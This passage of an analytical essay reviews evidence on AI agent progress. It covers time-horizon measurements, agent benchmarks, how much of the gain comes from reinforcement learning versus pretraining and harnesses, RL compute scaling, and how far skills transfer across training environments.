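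Two studies of people working with AI also suggest improvement. METR found that models from early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source developers, while newer ones appeared to speed them up substantially. The real speedup is probably larger than the second study measured, because some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two generations more directly. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task. Because people could supply the planning and error correction that an independent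 agent would need, the result shows that the newer model was more useful on a day-long job, but not that it could have done the job alone.

### Computer use and games

OSWorld 2.0 scores agents on whether they correctly complete tasks in ordinary applications, operating a computer through its screen as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reduced the gap to a perfect score by a fifth. The estimated time per task also fell, from roughly 75 minutes to 40. These figures come from the model's developer, but the test adds to METR's evidence because the agent has to use software designed for people.

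The best recent result on games is the 99.9% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. It scores well by completing levels without using many more actions than people need. Because each game requires some learning during play, the result is notable evidence that agents can do more than repeat familiar procedures. But the games are small compared with running a business for a simulated year, where an early decision about stock or prices can cause trouble months later. With a score this high, ARC-AGI-3 also can't measure further progress.

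### Professional and office work

Agents do less well on some tests closer to professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. The researchers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and the best model scored 12%. They aimed for tasks at the limit of what models can do, so the low score doesn't contradict the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, and it leaves plenty of room to measure later generations.

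Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its general index of AI capabilities. But a single pass mark can hide improvement. A model whose reports go from needing a complete rewrite to needing an hour of editing has become much more useful, even if it still fails.

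Evidence from inside AI companies raises doubts about the trend. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal reports that Naam's analysis of company data gives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons could be shorter on company tasks and still grow just as fast, but Naam also argues that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

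If that difference lasts, it would be evidence against Kwa and colleagues' earlier finding that performance improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. But four months is a short period, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Testing several generations of models on a fixed set of workplace tasks would separate these explanations.

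### Gains without a clear cause

In the table, each company's later models have horizons at least as long as their predecessors' on the same version of METR's tasks. Recent generations also improved on coding and computer-use tests, though by very different amounts. These results are strong evidence that agents have improved steadily on checkable work, but weaker evidence that post-training caused the improvement. Companies usually change several things between releases, and comparing finished products can't separate the effects of each change. For example, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", and it updated its Codex harness at the same time.

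## How much post-training contributed, and what more of it buys

A newer agent may do better because it has a better pretrained model, more reinforcement learning, more inference compute or a better harness. To measure the effect of one cause, a researcher has to change it and hold the other three fixed. Developers rarely publish such comparisons for their best models, so most of the evidence comes from smaller, open ones.

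### Changing one thing at a time

| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Better pretrained model | The pretrained model | Post-training method, inference compute, harness |
| More RL | The amount of RL | Pretrained model, inference compute, harness |
| More inference compute | The tokens or attempts allowed | The model's weights, harness |
| Better harness | The harness | The model's weights, inference compute |

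In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the effect of RL. They trained an open model with 122 billion weights to work at a Linux command line, and tested it in the same harness before post-training, after imitation training and after RL.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, tasks solved | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
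| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, average partial credit | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, RL accounted for 14.6 of the 20.2 points gained. Most of RL's gain came from medium-difficulty tasks, where success rose from 58% to 78%. On the hardest tasks it rose only from 30% to 33%. The reported score of 64.0% is slightly inflated, because the team tested the model on this benchmark every ten training steps and reported the best result.

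The comparison didn't hold inference compute fixed. The agent averaged 31.5 turns per task after imitation and 94.4 after RL. Some of the extra turns were useful persistence, but on six tasks the RL-trained agent used between 164 and 473 turns and ran out of time without a solution.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Anthropic model it probably came from. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better at competition mathematics. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. On this evidence, much of RL's benefit requires extra tokens each time someone uses the model. That isn't true of all RL, though. K2-Horizon's office-work agent did better work in fewer turns as its training went on.

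Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on records of chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles, to isolate the effect of pretraining (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026). Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL and improved faster as RL continued. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

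Because better pretraining makes RL more effective, there is no single correct figure for how much of an agent's improvement came from RL. Suppose RL raises an old pretrained model's score from 20% to 30%, and a new one's from 30% to 60%. A developer who switches to the new model and adds RL goes from 20% to 60%. RL accounts for 10 of those 40 points if we measure its effect on the old model, and 30 if we measure it on the new one.

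### One model in two harnesses

Yang and colleagues also list scores for commercial models in their own test harness and in the developers' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the test harness and 70.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 solved 54.8% in the test harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.4's 22.5-point difference between harnesses is larger than T1's total gain from post-training.

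These differences probably overstate the effect of the harness. The scores in the developers' harnesses come from public leaderboards, where models may have had more time or reasoned at greater length. Yang and colleagues limited each attempt to an hour and turned explicit reasoning off in their standard configuration. Some of the harness effect may also come from post-training, because a model trained in one harness learns its commands and conventions. T1, unlike the commercial models, was trained in the test harness, so its lead over GPT-5.4 there is weak evidence that it is the better agent.

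*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and Thomas, August 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, using a new harness from Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training and computing services. That score is above the reported level of human experts. In this harness, the model's only tool is a Python session that stays open throughout the job. The model's history is stored there as data it can search with code, so it can still find details that have dropped out of its context window. It can also start copies of itself to handle parts of the work, and rewrite its own instructions, notes and stored skills as it learns.

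The maker reported this result for its own product, and a single score can't show how much of the performance came from the harness. Measuring that would require running Opus 5 in a plain harness with the same inference compute. Comparing the score with GPT-6 Astra's slightly higher one doesn't help, because both the model and the harness differ. Karten and colleagues say that a harness's performance depends on the model as well as the harness's design. A weak model might gain little from being able to rewrite its own instructions, or might make them worse.

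### Ability or reliability

RL could improve an agent by teaching it to do things it couldn't do before, or by making it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a particular problem on each try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

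A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL only improves reliability, the model from before RL should catch up with the RL-trained one when both get enough tries.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with RL solved more problems than the original models when each had one or a few tries, but fewer when each had many. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, as RL continued, the share of its training problems that a model solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) fell.

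RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64 because it may lead the model to concentrate on one approach and abandon others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, which require different approaches. After RL it always uses the first approach, so it always solves the first problem and never the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10% to 50%, but its average pass@64 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

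A model can reach a correct mathematical answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set, the original model reached the correct answer to 25 problems and gave at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25 correctly and gave at least one sound solution to 23. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain much of the result. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

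Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time did not create new reasoning abilities, but that training a model to imitate a stronger one could. They suggested that longer training, or many steps of interaction with an environment, might give a different result, and researchers have since tried both.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the *ProRL* project, which trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for longer, about 2,000 steps, on a mixture of reasoning tasks. The project reported that the trained model used solution strategies beyond those of the original. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later found that RL can raise or lower pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, depending on the model, the training problems and the test.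 RL on mathematics usually raised pass@1 on mathematical tests but lowered pass@1024. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, one model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies models used before and after training, sampling 16 solutions to each of 240 problems each time. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear among the original model's 16. In one programming problem, the original model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model usually used a faster binary search.

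That doesn't prove the original model couldn't do the binary search. A strategy that a model uses in 5% of its attempts has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, RL can raise pass@k at a large $k$ just by making rare strategies more common. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it could also bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent. RL also reinforced some wrong moves, and pass@16 hardly changed in their larger models.

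Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions using a search tool, and gave each version 64 tries with up to five rounds of interaction. The hardest questions required the agent to use the result of one search to choose the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

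| 100 problems of each kind | Original | After imitation | After RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only by original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks that require dependent steps, but their evidence is thin. They found 5 gains and 1 loss, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search problem gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and the chance falls to about 4%, so there probably was some gain. But it isn't clear that the gain was specific to dependent steps. The training also covered only 200 problems, far fewer than a commercial developer would use.

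The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 tries has the ability in the sense that pass@k measures, but too unreliably to be useful. If RL raises the success rate to one in ten, the model has gained an ability for practical purposes.

### Reliability can lengthen tasks

Suppose a job has eight stages and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each. It finishes the whole job 0.4% of the time, and would need about 177 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Someone would then have to find the successful attempt among the failures. If RL raises the chance for each stage to 95%, the agent finishes 66% of the time on its first attempt. It could already do every stage before RL, but the whole job is now within its time horizon, because time horizons measure success on single attempts.

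Yue and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether RL adds new abilities, but they also suggest that it could make models much more reliable. For all six RL algorithms they tested, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. In principle, an ideal training method could have closed that gap without adding any new ability.

This kind of progress ends when a job requires something the model practically never does. If one of the eight stages has a one-in-a-million chance of success, perfecting the other seven won't help. Longer projects are more likely to include such a stage, especially if Ruthenis is right that they move far from anything in the training data. Better pretraining or imitation of people could make success at that stage more likely, and RL could then make it reliable.

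### What another tenfold of RL buys

Even if RL could still improve models a lot, the improvement may become too expensive. Ord made this argument in October 2025, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1 showing its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 100 times as much inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much.

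In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, which fits this estimate. Ord's general rule is that ten times more RL compute improves performance about as much as three times more inference compute. The move from o3 to GPT-5 fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL, but Ord infers that amount from the pattern itself, so the fit isn't independent evidence for the rule.

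Despite this poor rate of return, scaling up RL at first improved models for little extra compute, because developers had been using so little on it. If a developer starts with RL at 0.1% of pretraining compute, RL can grow 1,000-fold before it matches pretraining.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
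|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | – |
| 1% | 1.01 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 10 times | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 times | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Under Ord's rule, each step raises the score on a test like AIME by roughly the same amount, around 15 points, until the score nears its maximum. The first three steps together only double the cost of training, but the next three would then multiply it by 500.

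In 2025, developers differed in how much compute they used for RL relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so RL compute could grow 27-fold before the two were equal. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it, and that "another jump or two" might still come from 10 or 100 times more RL. After that, Ord expected most further gains from scaling to come from more inference compute, which raises the cost of every use.

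Ord also estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match one of the jumps between early GPT generations, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. This estimate is much less certain. It assumes that 100 times more pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference, and that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, which squares the 1,000. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the required increase would be about 30,000-fold.

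The comparison with inference also assumes that either kind of compute can replace the other. That may be true over the range in OpenAI's charts, but a model without enough RL may stop benefiting from extra tokens. Running GPT-4 for much longer would not have made it match GPT-5. If longer runs help only after enough RL, the two kinds of compute are complements, and the training deserves part of the credit for what longer runs achieve.

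Ord links RL's poor return on compute to the small amount of information in each episode, but that can't be the whole explanation. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach every level of performance, its curve would start later but rise just as fast for each tenfold increase in compute. For the curve to rise more slowly, learning must become less efficient as training continues. This could happen if episodes get longer during training. If episode length grows in proportion to the number of episodes so far, 100 times as much compute produces only ten times as many episodes.

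Longer tasks need not have this effect if their length stays constant during training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier research by Hilton and colleagues in which a task's horizon changed the compute needed to reach a given performance, but not the exponent relating performance to compute. If that holds for language-model agents, moving to longer tasks multiplies the compute needed for training by some factor, but doesn't make each further tenfold increase in compute less useful.

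### Curves that flatten

Ord's rule describes a straight line when performance is plotted against the logarithm of compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL experiments, mostly in mathematics, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better. If $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $C$ is the RL compute, the success rate is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

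Here $A$ is the ceiling that the model approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

In one set of comparisons, ScaleRL, the method Khatri and colleagues recommend, had an exponent $B$ of about 2, which means a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain with nine times as much compute. Another tenfold increase takes it to 99.9%. This curve rises much faster than Ord's line and flattens much earlier. The two can be compatible because Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the training problems fixed during each run, while OpenAI may have changed its problems and methods between o1 and o3. A long straight trend could then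 consist of many S-shaped curves, each beginning as the previous one flattens.

The ceilings moved when Khatri and colleagues changed the method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer responses slowed learning at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth as much RL compute. The researchers left the study of agents that take many turns to future work, so their results give no ceiling for agency, but they do show that a plateau in one training run is weak evidence that RL in general has reached its limit.

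Plateaus are also hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of two training runs, and the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that added programming began to flatten. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for programming and planning.

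*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against assuming that every reinforcement learning (RL) environment has scaling laws. In Craftax, a game used for RL research, the fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance achievable with each amount of compute did not follow one straight line throughout training. A trend measured on competition mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how agents will improve at running a business.

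### More environments or more attempts

For agents, "more RL" can mean more environments, more tasks or more attempts at each task, and these don't help equally. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied each one separately for models with 4 to 14 billion weights. They measured performance by a loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted

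$$L = L_\infty + K D^{-\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of environments, tasks or attempts, $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ becomes, and $K$ is a constant. A higher $\alpha$ means a greater benefit from each doubling. For an 8-billion-weight model in mathematics and programming, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removed about 25% of the reducible loss, compared with 16% for tasks and 7% for attempts.

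The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and kind of work that the researchers tested. However, an "environment" could be either a variation on an existing one or an entirely new code repository, app or website. In mathematics and programming, all the environments were variations on one Python tool. In the other kinds of work, the researchers could separate the two, and new environments had an exponent of 0.44, against 0.28 for variations. Fresh content in the same setting, such as another problem from the same repository, had an exponent of only 0.07.

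In one comparison, two training runs with the same total compute differed by 14 points in success because they divided it differently. So a measure of total RL compute leaves out much of what determines the result. It also leaves out the work of building new environments, which may become a larger constraint than compute. Under the formulas He and colleagues derive, a developer with 100 times more compute should use about five times as many environments, three and a half times as many tasks, twice as many attempts at each task, and a model three times as large.

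Better allocation alone does not overturn Ord's argument. The method from He and colleagues saved up to a factor of 1.7 in compute, or about a quarter of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. But other improvements can be added to it. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves the state of the environment during a long programming task, so that after a failure the agent can resume from a promising intermediate point instead of starting again. Training a 27-billion-weight model this way beat standard GRPO by 13.9 points on three long-horizon programming benchmarks and cut the time per training step by 39.5%. By Ord's rule for AIME, a gain of that size would take nearly ten times more RL compute. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but part of RL's inefficiency on long tasks is clearly an engineering problem.

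Shen and colleagues' chess experiments also bear on how much compute developers should put into RL. As the total compute budget for the smallest model in this comparison grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32%, because further pretraining brought diminishing returns. These were tiny models playing chess, and the best share for a frontier model may be quite different. Still, the result is a reason to allocate compute according to whether more of it would help more in RL or in pretraining, rather than to stop scaling RL once it uses as much compute as pretraining.

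### Progress since the argument

Agents have kept improving quickly since Ord wrote, with time horizons growing about tenfold per year by METR's latest estimate. This is consistent with Ord's view that one or two more jumps were possible. But we can estimate how much RL this growth would have required if RL had been its only cause.

Going from 20% to 80% success multiplies the odds by 16. On METR's success curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, this corresponds to a time horizon 16 to 30 times as long, or four to five doublings. If success on agent tasks rose with RL compute as AIME scores did, those doublings would take 10,000 times more RL compute, so each tenfold increase in compute would add slightly more than one doubling. Increasing horizons tenfold in a year would then take 500 to 2,000 times more RL compute that year.

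No developer that already spent as much on RL as on pretraining could have afforded that. Either RL has improved performance on agent tasks more than Ord's rule implies, or much of the progress came from other sources, such as better pretraining, better environments, more efficient algorithms, more inference compute and better harnesses. Published results don't show how much each contributed.

More inference compute probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's coding index while using far fewer tokens.

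## Whether skill learned on some tasks carries over to others

Whether general post-training can keep improving agents depends on transfer between tasks, because nobody can build a training environment for every kind of work. If agents learn habits that carry over, training in a few thousand environments might improve them at nearly everything.

### What a test of transfer needs

To test for transfer, a researcher trains a model on one set of environments, freezes its weights, and tests it in environments with different tools, rules and goals. The researcher also runs the same test on the model from before this training, with the same harness and inference compute.

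How well a skill carries over depends heavily on how much the test differs from the training. If an agent has practised easy repairs on the invoicing program, harder repairs on that program test transfer to harder tasks in the same environment. Repairs on a different program with different tools test transfer to a new environment, and reconciling a set of accounts tests transfer to a new domain. Transfer to longer versions of a task is a separate question, and the earlier evidence on it was mixed.

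A gain of five points is hard to interpret alone, because some tests are harder to improve on than others. It helps to compare it with what direct practice would achieve:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{\text{gain on a test after training elsewhere}}{\text{gain on that test after training for it directly}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means training on other tasks works as well as direct practice, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative ratio means it makes performance worse.

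### Strong transfer within an environment, weak transfer outside it

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*) used RL to train models with 3 and 7 billion weights, each in one of five text environments, then tested each model in all five. The environments were WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

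Skill transferred well to harder tasks in the same environment. Training the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its success on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Across the five environments, training on easy tasks raised its success on hard tasks by an average of 40 percentage points, nearly 90% of the 45-point gain from training on the hard tasks themselves.

On average, both models gained less than a tenth as much in new environments as in the ones they trained on. The larger model gained 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in others, while the smaller one gained 51 and 3.3. The larger model improved in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, but the gains varied widely. Training on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, about a third of the gain from training on WebShop itself. Before training, the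 agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search box. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details instead.

Training on BabyAI lowered the same model's WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had learned to depend on that list. Training in a single environment can therefore make an agent rely on help that other environments don't provide.

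A developer can produce a versatile agent even if skills transfer weakly between tasks. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in all five environments one after another, it did about as well as a model trained on a mixture of them, and it mostly kept its earlier skills. For example, its WebShop score was 86.5% after training on WebShop and 86.3% after further training on TextCraft. This supports the weakest version of the claim that general post-training can keep improving agency.

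### When training makes an agent worse elsewhere

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that RL in one environment usually lowered scores in others. They used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Because the model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, the researchers prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with RL on WebShop, and the other to imitate expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the original model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

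Performance declined in 16 of 18 comparisons on environments that a model had not trained on during the main RL stage. The table gives averages for the starting model that had been trained to imitate demonstrations.

| RL environment | Change there (points) | Average change in the other three (points) | Characters per observation | Average steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
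| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their general ability when they train in environments that require complex planning and sorting through a lot of information. This correlation is weak evidence because it covers only four environments. Attempts in ALFWorld were almost as long as those in SciWorld, and the measure of planning partly reflects how often the model failed, because every failed attempt counted as 50 steps.

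The researchers then tested the effect of information directly. In about half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld house. In all six comparisons, total scores in the other environments were 6% to 43% higher than after training without the added text. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below those of the starting model, so the extra text reduced the harm from narrow training without producing much positive transfer. Nobody has run a similar experiment on planning complexity in these environments.

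Written reasoning also protected the agent's performance on tasks it wasn't trained on. In one pair of training runs on ALFWorld, the model gained 51 points there when it acted without reasoning first and 47 when it reasoned. But the model that didn't reason scored 0.8% on WebShop, compared with 15.2% for the one that did. So we can't tell from a score on the training environment whether a model has learned a general method or a shortcut.

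Liu's experiments showed declines, while Xi and colleagues found small average gains, partly because the starting models differed. Both of Liu's had just practised in some of the test environments, so part of the decline was the loss of that recent training. In both studies, practice in one environment did little, on average, to improve a small model's performance in others.

### From office work to programming

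In a Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) got better results with a broader training set. They trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 tasks in 27 categories. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and command lines, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. The model first imitated 3,000 recordings of a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and was then trained with RL on the same tasks.

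| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks held out from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon, work across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4, calling functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real programs | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

SWE-Bench Pro is the most informative of these tests because Toolathlon shares some tools with the training tasks, and Terminal-Bench uses a command line, as some of the training did. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was a third of the gain on held-out office tasks.

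*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent trained on office work solved 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it had failed before the training. The net gain was about 42 of 731 tasks, so the trained agent must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in 10,000 tests, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. However, there was only one training run, so this doesn't rule out variation between runs.

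After training, the agent also ran formal tests in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. In one task, the original agent wrote a correct parser, then broke it to pass an outdated test that expected the old behaviour. The trained agent recognised that the test was outdated. The original agent made a similar mistake when planning a student's courses. It noted that first-year courses were not allowed, then added one while fixing an overloaded semester.

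Factors other than office practice could also explain the result. The model may have learned working habits from Kimi K2.6's recordings, and the study did not test imitation and RL separately. The reward also gave weak attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally, which could raise scores wherever the original model gave up early. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a comparison model on an equal amount of programming, so the transfer ratio is unknown. Surge AI sells such environments, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

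*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) avoids the problem of imitation by using RL alone to train a larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. It then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. The paper attributes the transfer to "a way of finishing work", which is plausible because the original model often came close. On the DeepSWE benchmark, its median failed attempt passed 86% of the target tests. One of the six benchmarks, SWE-Marathon, has builds that take several hours, far longer than the training tasks. But the results are mainly evidence of transfer between programming tasks, so they can't confirm that training on office work improves coding.

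### From programming to web research

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence designed *AREX-2* (2026) around the idea that improving a solution over many rounds is a skill independent of subject. The team collected recordings of an agent working for hours on machine-learning and programming problems. It kept the recordings with good final results, including the failed experiments along the way. It then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the steps that made progress, without using reinforcement learning.

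The new recordings contained no web research, yet the model scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The team's previous model, which was much larger at 122 billion weights, scored 82.5%. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the new model scored 92.2% and the old one 85.4%.

These results don't establish transfer, because the two models started from different base models. The previous model, described in *AREX* (2026), used the Qwen3.5 family, while its successor started from the newer Qwen3.8, which may already have been better at research. The team argues that any gain must come from the new programming data, since both models also trained on the same web-research recordings, but testing this would require training Qwen3.8 on those recordings alone. The team did compare the trained model with the original in machine learning, where training raised the score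 from 68.2% to 81.8% with the same reference notes and number of rounds, but the model had practised in that domain.

### Adding more kinds of environment

The most controlled evidence on variety comes from He and colleagues, who trained agents to fix programs in 64 environments and varied how many code repositories those environments came from. They tested the agents on repositories outside the training set.

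| Repositories in training | Variants of each | Success on new repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 32 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 25.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 26.1% |

The gain from doubling the number of repositories fell from 4.4 points for the first doubling to 0.9 for the third. These figures understate the value of adding repositories, because each doubling also halved the number of variants of each one. An agent trained on apps also did better on tasks involving unfamiliar apps when its training covered more apps. Each of these results is within one domain, so they show that practice on many programs helps with a new program. The general claim also requires skill to carry over to other kinds of tasks, which these results don't show.

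*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, tested variety on a larger scale. The researchers had language models build databases and tools around real services, then trained a model with 8 billion weights in up to 1,978 of the resulting environments. Its average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them, though the gains shrank after about 500. Half of the increase came from one web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. On another outside test, which involved controlling a browser, the model scored 4% both before and after training.

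*RLVE* (2025) found that training on more environments improved four models' performance on 50 unfamiliar reasoning environments, and that more data from the same environments was not enough. But these environments tested reasoning rather than long agent tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual tasks and found that broad training sets helped with other single-turn tasks, but that transfer between multi-turn games was sparser and more fragile. For instance, training on the game Frozen Lake lowered the score on the number puzzle 2048 by 2.7 points. Since agency involves many turns, single-turn results probably overstate how well it transfers.

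More varied training has therefore improved transfer to nearby tasks, usually with diminishing gains. None of the experiments covered here shows performance in distant domains improving steadily as the number of training domains grows. The survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) also identifies diminishing benefits from adding more varied environments as a key challenge.

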